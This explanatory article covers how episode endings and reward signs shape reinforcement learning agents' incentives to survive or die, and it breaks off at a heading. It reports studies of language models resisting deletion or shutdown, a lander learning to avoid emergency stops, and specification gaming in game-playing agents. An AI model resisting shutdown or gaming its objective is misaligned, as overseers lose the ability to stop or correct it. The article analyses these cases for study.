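# Survival-linked reward inside reinforcement learning episodes

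## How an episode ends and what ending does to reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers use it to train game players, walking robots, driving controllers and, more recently, language models. In many of these settings, the program controls something that can fail for good, such as a game character that can die, a robot that can fall over or a car that can crash. Failure usually ends the attempt, so the program can't earn any more points. If it would otherwise have kept earning them, then in learning to maximize its score it also learns to delay failure, even without being told to stay alive. Any scoring system in which a longer attempt earns more is a survival-linked reward, whether or not its designer intended that.

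The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. A standard teaching example is CartPole, a simulated cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. At each time step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing) and pushes the cart left or right. The rule that turns the four numbers into a push is the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights. After each push the environment returns new readings and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a start position to an end, after which the environment resets and another begins.

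Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now, and a reward of +1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 rather than infinity.

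The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following the policy from that state on. Many algorithms estimate it by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to correct another. When the agent moves from state s to state s' and receives reward r, the algorithm shifts its estimate of V(s) slightly toward the target r + γV(s'), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the return still to come. Over millions of steps, these updates pass information about distant rewards back to the states that lead to them.

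### Two kinds of ending

The recipe needs a rule for the last step of an episode, where there may be nothing still to come. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task: the pole falls, the character dies, the robot reaches its goal. Truncation is an ending imposed from outside the task, most often a time limit that a programmer sets so that training does not spend all day on one run. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of a widely used library of environments, gives each its own target:

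- after termination, the target is r
- after truncation, the target is r + γV(s')

The first line contains everything the basic algorithm computes about death. No reward arrives after a terminal state, so the sum of later rewards is zero. The usual formalism gets the same result by treating the end as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward. *ReBound*, a 2026 paper on training cars for agile driving, shows that when a collision ends the episode, the learned value of an action is the expected return up to the first collision and excludes any reward that would have followed.

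The state after death is worth zero, even if the designer adds a penalty for dying, because the penalty is part of r, the reward for the final step. Whether that zero is a loss depends on what the agent could expect by living. An agent that could expect another 80 points loses 80 by dying, but if it could expect −80, zero would be an improvement. The sign of the rewards therefore determines whether an agent avoids the end of an episode or seeks it.

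This zero is also somewhat artificial. After a character dies, the environment resets and the same policy goes on collecting reward in the next episode, but none of that reward counts toward the value of dying. Programmers have to enforce this separation. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast graphics-processor code for these calculations, points out that successive episodes are stored one after another in memory, so the entry after a terminal step belongs to the next episode and cannot be used as a continuation. Without the separation, the code would count expected reward from the next episode toward the value of dying.

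When a time limit truncates an episode, the run could have continued from its last state. The algorithm therefore uses its best estimate of the future reward from that state, instead of the zero it uses after termination.

### How researchers came to separate them

For years, much of the software treated terminations and time limits alike. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) formally explained the resulting problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If a time limit counts as a termination and the agent's inputs do not include a clock, the same situation gets two different targets. For a well-balanced robot in mid-episode, the target includes future reward, but for the same robot in the same pose at the time limit, it includes none. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, so it learns an inaccurate average of the two targets.

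Their remedy depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. Their toy problem shows why. The agent starts in a safe state where nothing happens and can jump to a second state for a reward of 1, but it is then trapped there and receives a reward of -1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that receives the remaining time can learn this, but without that input it does best to stay where it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, agents that received the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before time ran out. They gained distance and ended in a position from which the robot would have fallen, but this didn't reduce their reward because the episode ended first.

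If the time limit is only a convenience of training, the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state, as in the second target above. With that change, Pardo and colleagues trained a hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The robot and the physics are the same in both experiments, but staying upright at the end of the run matters only when the algorithm counts reward beyond the limit. This is fairly direct evidence that the value of survival to such an agent is set by the reward still to come. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, make the same point with a racing car. If finishing the last lap terminates the episode, the car may cross the line on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If finishing the lap only truncates the episode, training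 favours driving as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over the measured laps.

Most programmers met the problem through a library called Gym, since succeeded by Gymnasium. Gym used to report the end of an episode with a single true-or-false flag, `done`, and recorded the reason in a separate field that many programs never read. The typical line of code multiplied V(s') by (1 − `done`), which sets the value of the future to zero at a time limit as well as at a death. In July 2022 the library's developers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, a standard algorithm, and only one handled the difference between the two endings correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Four tutorials are a small sample to support the claim in the notes to Gym's *0.25.0* release that a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations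 were incorrect, but people do copy code from tutorials.

Gym's developers considered several repairs that would have let old programs run unchanged, such as hiding extra information inside the existing flag, but rejected them because those programs would have silently kept the error. Gym's *Release notes for v0.26.0* announced that the library would return two flags by default, `terminated` and `truncated`. Only `terminated` means that future reward should be counted as zero. The distinction is now ordinary practice in research code, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard.

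The designer decides which endings belong to the task, since standard practice does not settle this, and the choice can be hard. The Farama Foundation's guide lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but the foundation's CartPole environment treats a cart running off the edge of the display as a termination. The choice can also change how an agent learns to respond to its operators. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) found that recording an emergency stop as a termination was enough to teach a simulated lander to avoid the stop, with no penalty attached.

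### CartPole in numbers

In CartPole, the agent receives a reward of +1 for every step, including the step on which it fails, according to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*. The episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and it truncates after 500 steps. A policy that keeps the pole up throughout therefore earns 500, and a policy that drops it at step 20 earns 20. The rules include no penalty for dropping the pole, so the second policy scores lower only because it misses the 480 points available in the remaining steps.

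The environment also offers an older scheme, named after the researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, that penalizes falling instead of rewarding staying up. It gives a reward of 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step that ends in failure. The table shows the total reward for three policies under each scheme, first as a plain sum and then with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Policy | +1 per step, plain sum | +1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −1 on failure, plain sum | −1 on failure, γ = 0.99 |
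|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the pole at step 20 | 20 | 18.2 | −1 | −0.83 |
| Drops the pole at step 400 | 400 | 98.2 | −1 | −0.018 |
| Keeps it up to the limit of 500 | 500 | 99.3 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, a penalty of −1 for falling gives the agent no reason to delay a fall. A fall at step 20 and a fall at step 400 both give a return of −1, and only a policy that avoids falling altogether does better. With discounting, the agent gains by postponing the fall, because a later penalty weighs less. The penalty is then equivalent to a reward of +1 for every step. For a policy that fails at step K, the discounted return is (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) under the per-step reward and −γᴷ⁻¹ under the penalty. With γ = 0.99, the first always equals 100 plus 99 times the second, so both schemes rank policies in the same order and have the same best policy.

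The last row of the table shows 99.3, while the formula gives 100 + 99 × 0 = 100, because the table leaves out the discounted value of the steps after the time limit, which the simulation never ran. The truncation target includes that value. For a policy that would never drop the pole, the correct target at step 500 is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as at any earlier step. Code that treats the time limit as a fall computes a target of 1, even though the pole is still upright.

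CartPole is an unusually clear case because staying up is the entire task. Hopper rewards forward movement and adds a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. When Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper without a clock input or discounting, training became unstable. One resulting behaviour was that the robot actively held its place and collected at least the bonus, instead of moving forward.

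### Three events called survival

People say the CartPole agent "survives" or "dies," and they use the same words when they ask whether an AI system would resist being switched off. These words refer to at least three different events.

The first is the death of a character within an episode. The environment resets, the program keeps running, and the weights remain. Training may well use data from the failed run to improve them. A policy can go through this event many thousands of times during training.

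In the second, somebody stops a running system by ending the process that computes the policy's actions. This is a shutdown when the people responsible for an AI system do it. The weights remain on disk, and another process can load them and continue. A shutdown may happen during an episode or between episodes, and the rewards don't reflect it unless somebody has built it into the environment.

The third event is the deletion or replacement of the trained weights. It does not require an interruption of service, since a new set can take over from the old one. Strictly speaking, training replaces the weights at every update, usually with a very slightly different set, so when a policy learns from a character's death, the first event causes a small version of the third.

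Language models can respond differently to the second and third events, and the difference can be measured. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, with all preferences and value judgments filtered out. Some versions learned that "I" means a particular set of weights, and others that it means the process now running. When given written proposals, versions that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, and versions that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. The weights versions also accepted having their own process ended and their own copy of the weights deleted in 74% of answers if an identical deployment would take over, against 18% if the substitute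 was an unrelated model. The models were only choosing among labelled options, and their answers need not match what they would do if they had real controls. Still, the results show that asking whether a model would resist shutdown is incomplete without specifying what is being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (2026) identifies the same problem in existing tests of shutdown avoidance, where the agent in question might be the model, one running instance of it or a single conversation.

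Survival-linked reward teaches a policy to avoid whatever ends the episode early, because the return includes no reward after a terminal state. A character's death in a story and the shutdown of the system itself normally don't affect the return. A CartPole policy has four inputs, all about a cart and a pole, so it can't detect that somebody is about to stop the program. A language model, however, can read both stories about dying characters and notices about its own shutdown. Does training it on episode endings teach it anything about death or shutdown?

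## When a reward-maximising agent avoids the end and when it seeks it

With γ = 0.99, an agent that could earn +1 per step forever loses a discounted return of 100 if it fails. If the designer changes the reward to −1 per step, continuing forever is worth −100 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent does best to fail as soon as it can. The task and the ways of failing are the same in both cases, and neither reward function includes a separate reward or penalty for failing.

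Designers use both signs on purpose. They commonly give a reward of −1 per step to make an agent hurry toward a goal, which works well if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) kept every learned reward at or below zero in a landing task, because an ending there usually meant success. Problems arise when the episode can also end in failure, or when someone shifts every reward by the same amount, assuming that only the differences between rewards matter.

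### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose an episode has T steps left, and each of them now pays an extra amount c. The return grows by

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT without discounting. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was. If the agent's actions affect the length, a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. With γ = 0.99, an episode with 10 steps left gains 9.6c and an episode with 100 steps left gains 63.4c. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number carries no such risk, since it stretches every return by the same factor and leaves the zero after death at zero.

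In an undiscounted example, one policy finishes a task in 10 steps and earns 10 points, while another takes 100 steps and earns 5.

| Added to every reward | Finishes in 10 steps | Dawdles for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9 | −5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 15 |

The ranking flips at c = 5/90, or about 0.056. The dawdling policy collects the bonus 100 times, so a bonus of just 0.1 per step gives it 10 points, as much as the task itself is worth.

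*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a small grid world in which an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, so it takes the shortest route. If the designer shifts the reward from −1 to +1 per step, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

Adding a positive constant c to every reward during an episode makes staying alive more valuable relative to dying, because the endless zeros after the episode stay the same. If those zeros are shifted by c too, the ranking of policies does not change. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) derive the correction in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*. If the designer subtracts b from every reward, the final reward should be reduced by b/(1 − γ) instead of b, since that is the discounted sum of subtracting b forever. Every policy's return then falls by exactly b/(1 − γ),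 however long its episodes last.

In CartPole, subtracting 1 from the usual reward on ordinary steps, and 100 on the step where the pole falls, gives the older reward scheme multiplied by 99. A designer can therefore move a survival incentive from the step rewards to a penalty at the end without changing which policy is best.

The general rule is a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. A designer may assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and give the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s'. Over an episode, these extra rewards cancel except for the potential at the start and at the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the standard way to keep the theorem valid for episodes that end is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. A constant shift corresponds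 to giving every non-terminal state the same potential, and the compensating reward at the end is the change from that potential to zero.

### Death as missing probability

The same dependence on the sign of the reward appears in the theory of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a generally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death precisely for AIXI and two related agents, and proved what follows from the definition.

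At each step the agent acts and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Ordinary probabilities for the next percept add up to 1, but some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can weed all of these out. Their probabilities can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective probability distribution a semimeasure. If the possible next percepts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, then 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability of dying at that step:

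L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts. Its policy chooses an action only in response to a percept, so the agent never acts again, and no reset follows.

They then construct a second environment that assigns the missing probability to a "death percept", which repeats forever with a reward of 0. Each policy's value is the same in both environments because the death percepts add nothing to the sum of rewards. An agent of this kind therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though no one specified that reward.

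Two theorems follow for AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value is not zero. An action that leads to certain, immediate death is worth 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, some alternative is worth more, so AIμ never takes the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every alternative is worth less, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one exists. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is therefore enough to make death the best outcome instead of the worst.

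A reward-maximising agent with positive rewards can still accept some risk of death, because the first theorem covers only certain death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 2 but half the time ends the run before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the risky action ended the run only one time in ten, always taking it would be worth about 1.64, and the agent would do so. The two actions are equally good when the risky one has a one-in-three chance of death.

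Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, and surviving leads it to underestimate its risk of death. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with a probability of 10% at every step. AIXI also considers a safe hypothesis, under which the environment produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. Each step that AIXI survives is certain under the safe hypothesis and only 90% likely under the true one, so surviving 20 steps multiplies the odds in favour of the safe hypothesis by about 8. Only AIXI's death could count as evidence for the true hypothesis, and AIXI never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that the chance of death AIXI expects from the actions it actually takes falls to zero over time, even if the true chance does not.

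This confidence need not extend to actions AIXI has never tried. If one action is safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gathers false evidence that jumping is harmless.

Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from these idealised agents, and agents in games and robotics do differ from them. A trained policy only approximates the best one, and may never have tried the action that would end its episode. It also learns from death, which AIXI cannot do, so the illusion of safety does not apply to a danger that kills a game character thousands of times during training.

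Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability should count as death at all. They know of no strong argument that it corresponds to a real chance of dying, and they suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. An agent could respond to that ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which the agent values the same as death. If rewards are negative, the worst continuation is the lowest reward forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it. The death-seeking theorem therefore depends on assigning zero value to the unpredicted future. That interpretation is debatable for AIXI, but in ordinary episodic training programmers set the value of everything after the episode's end to zero.

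Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent receiving them would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of making itself still more intelligent. They call the proposal tentative and concede that an agent looking for a way to destroy itself would also be dangerous.

### Penalties and prizes at the end

Designers often attach an explicit reward to the ending. Suppose every ordinary step pays r, and the agent can end the episode at any time for a final reward of R. Continuing forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so ending is better whenever R is greater than that. With −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a death penalty must exceed 100 points before staying alive is better.

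The threshold is the same if the agent can only postpone death. With a penalty of P points, surviving n more steps before dying changes the return by (1 − γⁿ)(P − 100), so postponing death raises the return only if P is above 100. Without discounting, no penalty is large enough to make an agent postpone a death it cannot escape, because it receives the same penalty in the end and loses another point for every step it waits.

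In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026), simulated agents lose 20 points and the episode ends if their physical fitness or sense of belonging falls to zero. At γ = 0.99, a steady loss of 0.1 points per step adds up to a discounted total of 10 over an endless life, so a reward-maximising agent would avoid the end. If the loss were 0.3 per step, the total would be 30, and the agent would do better to end the episode.

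A task can combine a prize for one ending with a penalty for another, as a delivery task in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* does. A van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. It gets +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the episode. Every other move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A van that needs 20 moves on ordinary road to reach its destination gets a total of 50 − 19 = 31. With a sheep in the next cell, hitting it would give a higher total only if the destination were more than 101 moves away. If reaching the destination gave 0 instead of +50, that threshold would fall to 51 moves.

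The grid also contains coins worth 1 point, which stay in place after the van drives over them. A coin at best cancels the road penalty, so the van cannot gain by driving in circles. Adding 1 to every reward would remove the penalty for ordinary road, and the van could then earn a point every two moves by driving on and off a coin forever.

With discounting, a reward at the end also makes the agent prefer to finish early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded only for success, in episodes that stop as soon as the outcome is known, maximises a discount-weighted probability of success. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, a plan that succeeds 80% of the time at step 10 is worth 0.73, while a slower plan that succeeds 95% of the time at step 100 is worth 0.35. Setting γ to 1 makes the agent maximise the plain probability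 of success, so it chooses the slower plan.

The size of an end-of-episode reward is hard to choose in practice. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), researchers training a controller for hospital ventilators wanted to reward the number of days a patient later spends off the machine. A large reward at the end of the episode outweighed the short-term rewards for safe readings. A smaller one had little influence on early decisions unless they raised γ, which made the value estimates less reliable. They considered giving the reward at every step instead, which would normally make longer episodes more attractive. This was safe for their reward because it shrinks to zero as an episode approaches its maximum length. A reward for the patient's survival does not shrink in this way, and they judged it unsuitable to give at every step.

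### How a bias goes unnoticed

These effects can arise even if the designer never thought about death. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) showed how large an unnoticed effect can be. In one task, an agent had to keep a simulated double pendulum upright for a reward of up to 10 points per step. Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, making them all negative, and trained 12 agents with each of two algorithms. In one of the two simulators he used, the average score, measured by the original rewards, fell from 8,662 to 35.5 with one algorithm and from 5,501 to 35.6 with the other. A score of 35 corresponds to a fall after about four steps. Scores hardly varied among the 12 agents trained with each algorithm, which suggests they all settled on the same behaviour.

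Kobayashi describes this as a failure to learn the optimal policy, and cites the 1999 theorem for the claim that subtracting a constant should leave that policy unchanged. The theorem does not support the claim here, because his episodes varied in length and he made no compensating change at the end. The best agents in his study scored about 9,358 on the original scale, which becomes −642 after the subtraction over a 1,000-step episode. An agent that falls on the fourth step scores about −4.5, so falling at once was the best policy under the reduced rewards.

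Kobayashi found the same pattern on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing in a coordinated way. All its rewards were negative, and an episode ended in failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure was set to zero, as is standard, the agents learned to overload the motors as quickly as possible. Kobayashi's remedy replaces the zero with a deliberately low estimate of what would have followed, and only the agents trained this way learned to swing properly. However, he ran just three trials per method, and the remedy can also make an agent undervalue endings that mean success.

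Some training programs also introduce the shift by routinely subtracting the average reward from every reward, because this often speeds up learning. If the average is positive, the subtraction weakens any incentive to survive, and if it is negative, it weakens any incentive to finish. De Asis and colleagues developed their correction for this procedure.

Safety limits can also create an incentive to seek the end. Some robotics programs treat each breach of a limit as a partial death by assigning the step a probability δ of ending the episode and multiplying its reward by 1 − δ. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this shrinks penalties along with rewards. If a robot would lose 5 points for jerky movement, a breach with δ = 0.8 cuts the loss to 1. The robot's designers responded by making every reward term zero or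 positive, so that they rewarded smooth movement instead of penalising jerky movement.

Some systems learn their reward function from people, who watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The standard method assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the constant can't be inferred from people's choices. The learned rewards can then be mostly positive or mostly negative for arbitrary reasons, and this affects whether the agent gets more reward by prolonging the episode or by ending it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports catastrophically poor results from this method in episodic grid worlds when the arbitrary constant was not corrected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it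 for Reward* (2023) corrects it by adding the endless zero-reward steps after termination to the training data, so that rewards during the episode are learned relative to the zero reward that follows it.

Algorithms that learn by imitating an expert have a similar weakness, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports measured biases toward both long and short episodes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes one in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. The reward at every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward long episodes does well on the first version and badly on the second, and one biased toward short episodes does the reverse. A biased algorithm can therefore look competent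 if it is tested on only one version, or on any benchmark in which the agent's whole task is to stay alive.

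## Recorded cases from games: pausing, stalling and dying on purpose

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that played the Nintendo version of Tetris badly until the screen was nearly full. The program then paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and never resumed. Murphy reported the case at a humorous computer science conference, with a note assuring readers that the work was real. The program was not a reinforcement learner and had no reward for surviving, though people often retell the case as an AI that learned to pause to avoid losing.

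### How the program chose its buttons

Murphy used two programs, one to deduce what winning is from watching a person play, and another to search for button presses that win.

The first program needs only a short recording, about a minute for Super Mario Bros. The Nintendo console has 2,048 bytes of general memory, where games store values such as the score and the player's position in fixed places. The program finds values that rose during the recording and treats raising them further as winning. A single byte can be misleading. In Super Mario Bros., the level number drops from 4 to 1 when the player moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1. The program therefore compares bytes in order of priority, so that the world number counts first and the level number only breaks ties. It builds many of these orderings and gives more weight to those whose values ended the recording much higher than they started.

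The second program plays the game in an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. An emulator can save its state and return to it, so the program can try some button presses, inspect the memory, go back and try others. It keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long, at 60 frames per second. In each round it tests possible next moves of 10 frames, runs the candidate sequences after each one, and commits to the move whose continuations raise the orderings most. It then replaces the worst candidates. An hour of computing yielded about 16 seconds of play.

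The program comes to favour button sequences that seemed to help earlier in the game, which is a slight form of learning, but it has no policy that training could improve over many games. When a game ends, it reads whatever the memory contains next instead of setting the value of the future to zero. Murphy notes that Mario's death hardly changes the memory until the game sends him back to a checkpoint. To avoid death, the program has to look ahead at least that far.

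### Why it paused

The program built its moves from short pieces of the human recording. The player had pressed the start button to get through the Tetris menus, and the same button pauses the game, so the program could try pausing.

It otherwise played terribly and never completed a line. Murphy judged its placement of pieces worse than random and suggested that the small number of points for each placed piece made dropping them quickly look like progress.

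He explained pausing when discussing another game, Bubble Bobble. Paused states probably looked like modest progress, he wrote, because values such as the music cursor, which tracks the position in the soundtrack, kept rising. The orderings for Tetris also appeared to include frame counters that rose steadily throughout the recording.

The scoring rule makes this explanation more plausible. It credits a possible next move for continuations that raise the orderings but doesn't penalize it for continuations that lower them. A pause that left every value unchanged would have earned nothing by itself, but a few rising counters could have made it score higher than any move that soon lost the game. Murphy reports no run with the counters removed, which would have tested this directly.

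### The same program threw lives away

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls a dinosaur called Bub, who traps monsters in bubbles. The program wasted Bub's first lives because dying looked like a fast way to return him to the corner where he started. On his last life, the program began to pause the game when the situation was bad. After one pause of about 1,000 frames, it resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession.

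The pause was useful because the search continued while the monsters stood still. A thousand frames amount to 100 rounds, and in each round the program replaced 12 of its 40 candidates, so it could try up to 1,200 new sequences before it had to move. A trained policy would not normally gain this advantage. If it has no memory and its weights are fixed, the same paused screen gives it the same choice of actions every time.

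In Super Mario Bros., the program finished the second level and then jumped straight into the first pit of the third. Murphy believed this was the best option by the program's measure. Falling set Mario back only one screen, the measure did not include his remaining lives, and the other options were probably making no progress. The program also lost lives in holes in Hudson's Adventure Island, probably for the same reason.

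The program was good at avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man, and even chased them down corridors when the emulator showed that they would turn around in time. But with 13 dots left on the first level, Pac-Man was too far from them for any candidate sequence to reach one. With nothing else to raise the score, the program ran him into the ghosts.

These deaths are easier to explain as the results of a search that assigned value to certain bytes and looked at most 13 seconds ahead. They would be hard to explain if the program had a general tendency to preserve its character.

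### When a pause pays

Suppose a reward-maximising agent is about to lose and can either accept the loss or pause forever. If both choices give zero reward from then on, their returns are equal. Pausing is better only if losing carries a penalty or the agent receives positive reward while paused. The table compares the discounted returns with γ = 0.99. The losing step receives the ordinary step reward as well as any penalty.

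| Reward per step, paused or not | Penalty for losing | Lose now | Pause forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| +1 | none | 1 | 100 |
| −0.05 | −10 | −10.05 | −5 |
| −1 | −10 | −11 | −100 |

If the penalty for losing is 10 points, the step cost has to exceed about 0.1 before losing becomes better than pausing. Points scored on the final move also count in favor of losing, so if the last Tetris piece earns a point and losing carries no penalty, the agent should play it.

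Usually the loss is not certain. If the agent has a probability q of escaping to a position worth V, and otherwise pays a penalty of P, playing on is better than a pause worth zero when

qV > (1 − q)P

With V = 90 and P = 10, a chance of escape above 10% is enough. Without a penalty, any chance is worth taking.

A survival bonus can make pausing attractive long before defeat is close. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, even while the game is paused, and active play adds another 0.5 but carries a 1% risk of death per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, always playing has an expected return of about 75, compared with 100 for pausing forever. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected return from playing rises to about 136. The two are equal at a risk of roughly 0.5%.

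The agent could also pause now and resume later, but it would return to the same position. If playing on is worth −10, waiting 100 steps reduces the discounted loss to 3.7 points, and waiting longer reduces it further, so the agent never resumes. If playing on has a positive value, waiting only delays the gain. An agent that receives no reward during the pause and discovers nothing new would therefore pause forever or not at all. Murphy's program could sensibly resume Bubble Bobble because it did discover something new.

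### How the lists describe these cases

The Tetris case appears in a well-known collection of examples of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without doing what the designer intended. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) introduced the collection, which covers reinforcement learning agents, evolutionary algorithms and other systems.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list, includes the entry "PlayFun algorithm pauses the game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing." PlayFun is Murphy's name for the search program, so the entry does not misdescribe it as a reinforcement learner. The phrase "to avoid losing" is harder to justify, because none of the objectives was written to represent a loss. According to the list, the program also "deliberately dies" in Bubble Bobble to teleport. Murphy does describe those deaths as looking like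 a fast way to the corner, but "deliberately" suggests an intention that the search did not need.

The list has about 60 entries, but it can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because Krakovna collected clear hacks rather than a sample of training runs. A run in which an agent had a pause button and ignored it would never appear. Murphy's paper is a little more informative because it documents all seven games he tried. He describes pausing as a way out of trouble in two of them, Tetris and Bubble Bobble. But this result comes from one search program, so it is weak evidence of how often trained agents would pause.

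### Agents that refuse to serve

Agents that do learn from reward have also stalled. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that agents trained on the Atari game Tennis effectively learn to do nothing and may not even serve. Random play loses far more points than it wins, and an agent can avoid those losses by never starting the point.

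Suppose winning a point gives +1, losing one gives −1, and a beginner wins one point in ten. Serving then has an expected reward of −0.8, while refusing to serve gives 0. A competent player would do better by serving, but the agent can't become competent without the practice it gets from serving. It may therefore refuse to serve even if a much better policy exists, whereas the Tetris player has no better move left because the next piece ends the game.

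A milder version appears in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), which trained an agent on a separate tennis simulation. The agent relied mostly on plain returns and defensive lobs, a style the paper calls "survival tennis". Its reward function punished lost points heavily but rewarded won points only moderately. If the reward were −2 for losing a point and +1 for winning one, for example, a shot that ended the rally would need to win more than two-thirds of the time to have a positive expected reward. Long rallies carried little risk because the simulated player did not tire and its opponents did not adapt. The agent won 98% of its evaluation matches, so its caution was effective under the simulation's rules.

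An emulator bug, rather than stalling, can also make a run go on forever without reward. Toromanoff and colleagues found that a bug in the Atari emulator regularly froze progress in BattleZone. Even 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game.

### Dying to repeat a level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects birdseed and runs from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned to die at a precise moment on Level 1. They then had to repeat part of that level, where they earned more points than they could on Level 2. The paper calls this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy make it worse, though a very different policy would be better. To find that better policy, an agent would have to play Level 2 badly for a long time before mastering it.

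The agent has an incentive to die because losing one life does not end the game. If a life spent repeating Level 1 earned 2,000 points and a life spent on Level 2 earned 500, the agent would gain by dying early. This advantage would shrink and eventually disappear as its play on Level 2 improved. An agent with no preference for death itself would still choose the actions leading to it if it estimated that they would bring more points.

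*Specification Gaming Examples* says that the agent kills itself on Level 1 to avoid losing on Level 2. This makes the behaviour sound like fear of a later defeat, whereas the original paper explains it by the points available on each level. The death alone is consistent with both explanations. To find out what the agent's network represents, researchers would have to examine the network or change the game, for instance by keeping the danger on Level 2 but offering more points there.

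Agents also seem to exploit Road Runner regularly. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that they typically reach superhuman scores with a score exploit that differs greatly from human play. This is better evidence of a recurring incentive than a single odd run, although it concerns one game that researchers already knew to be exploitable.

### How designers respond

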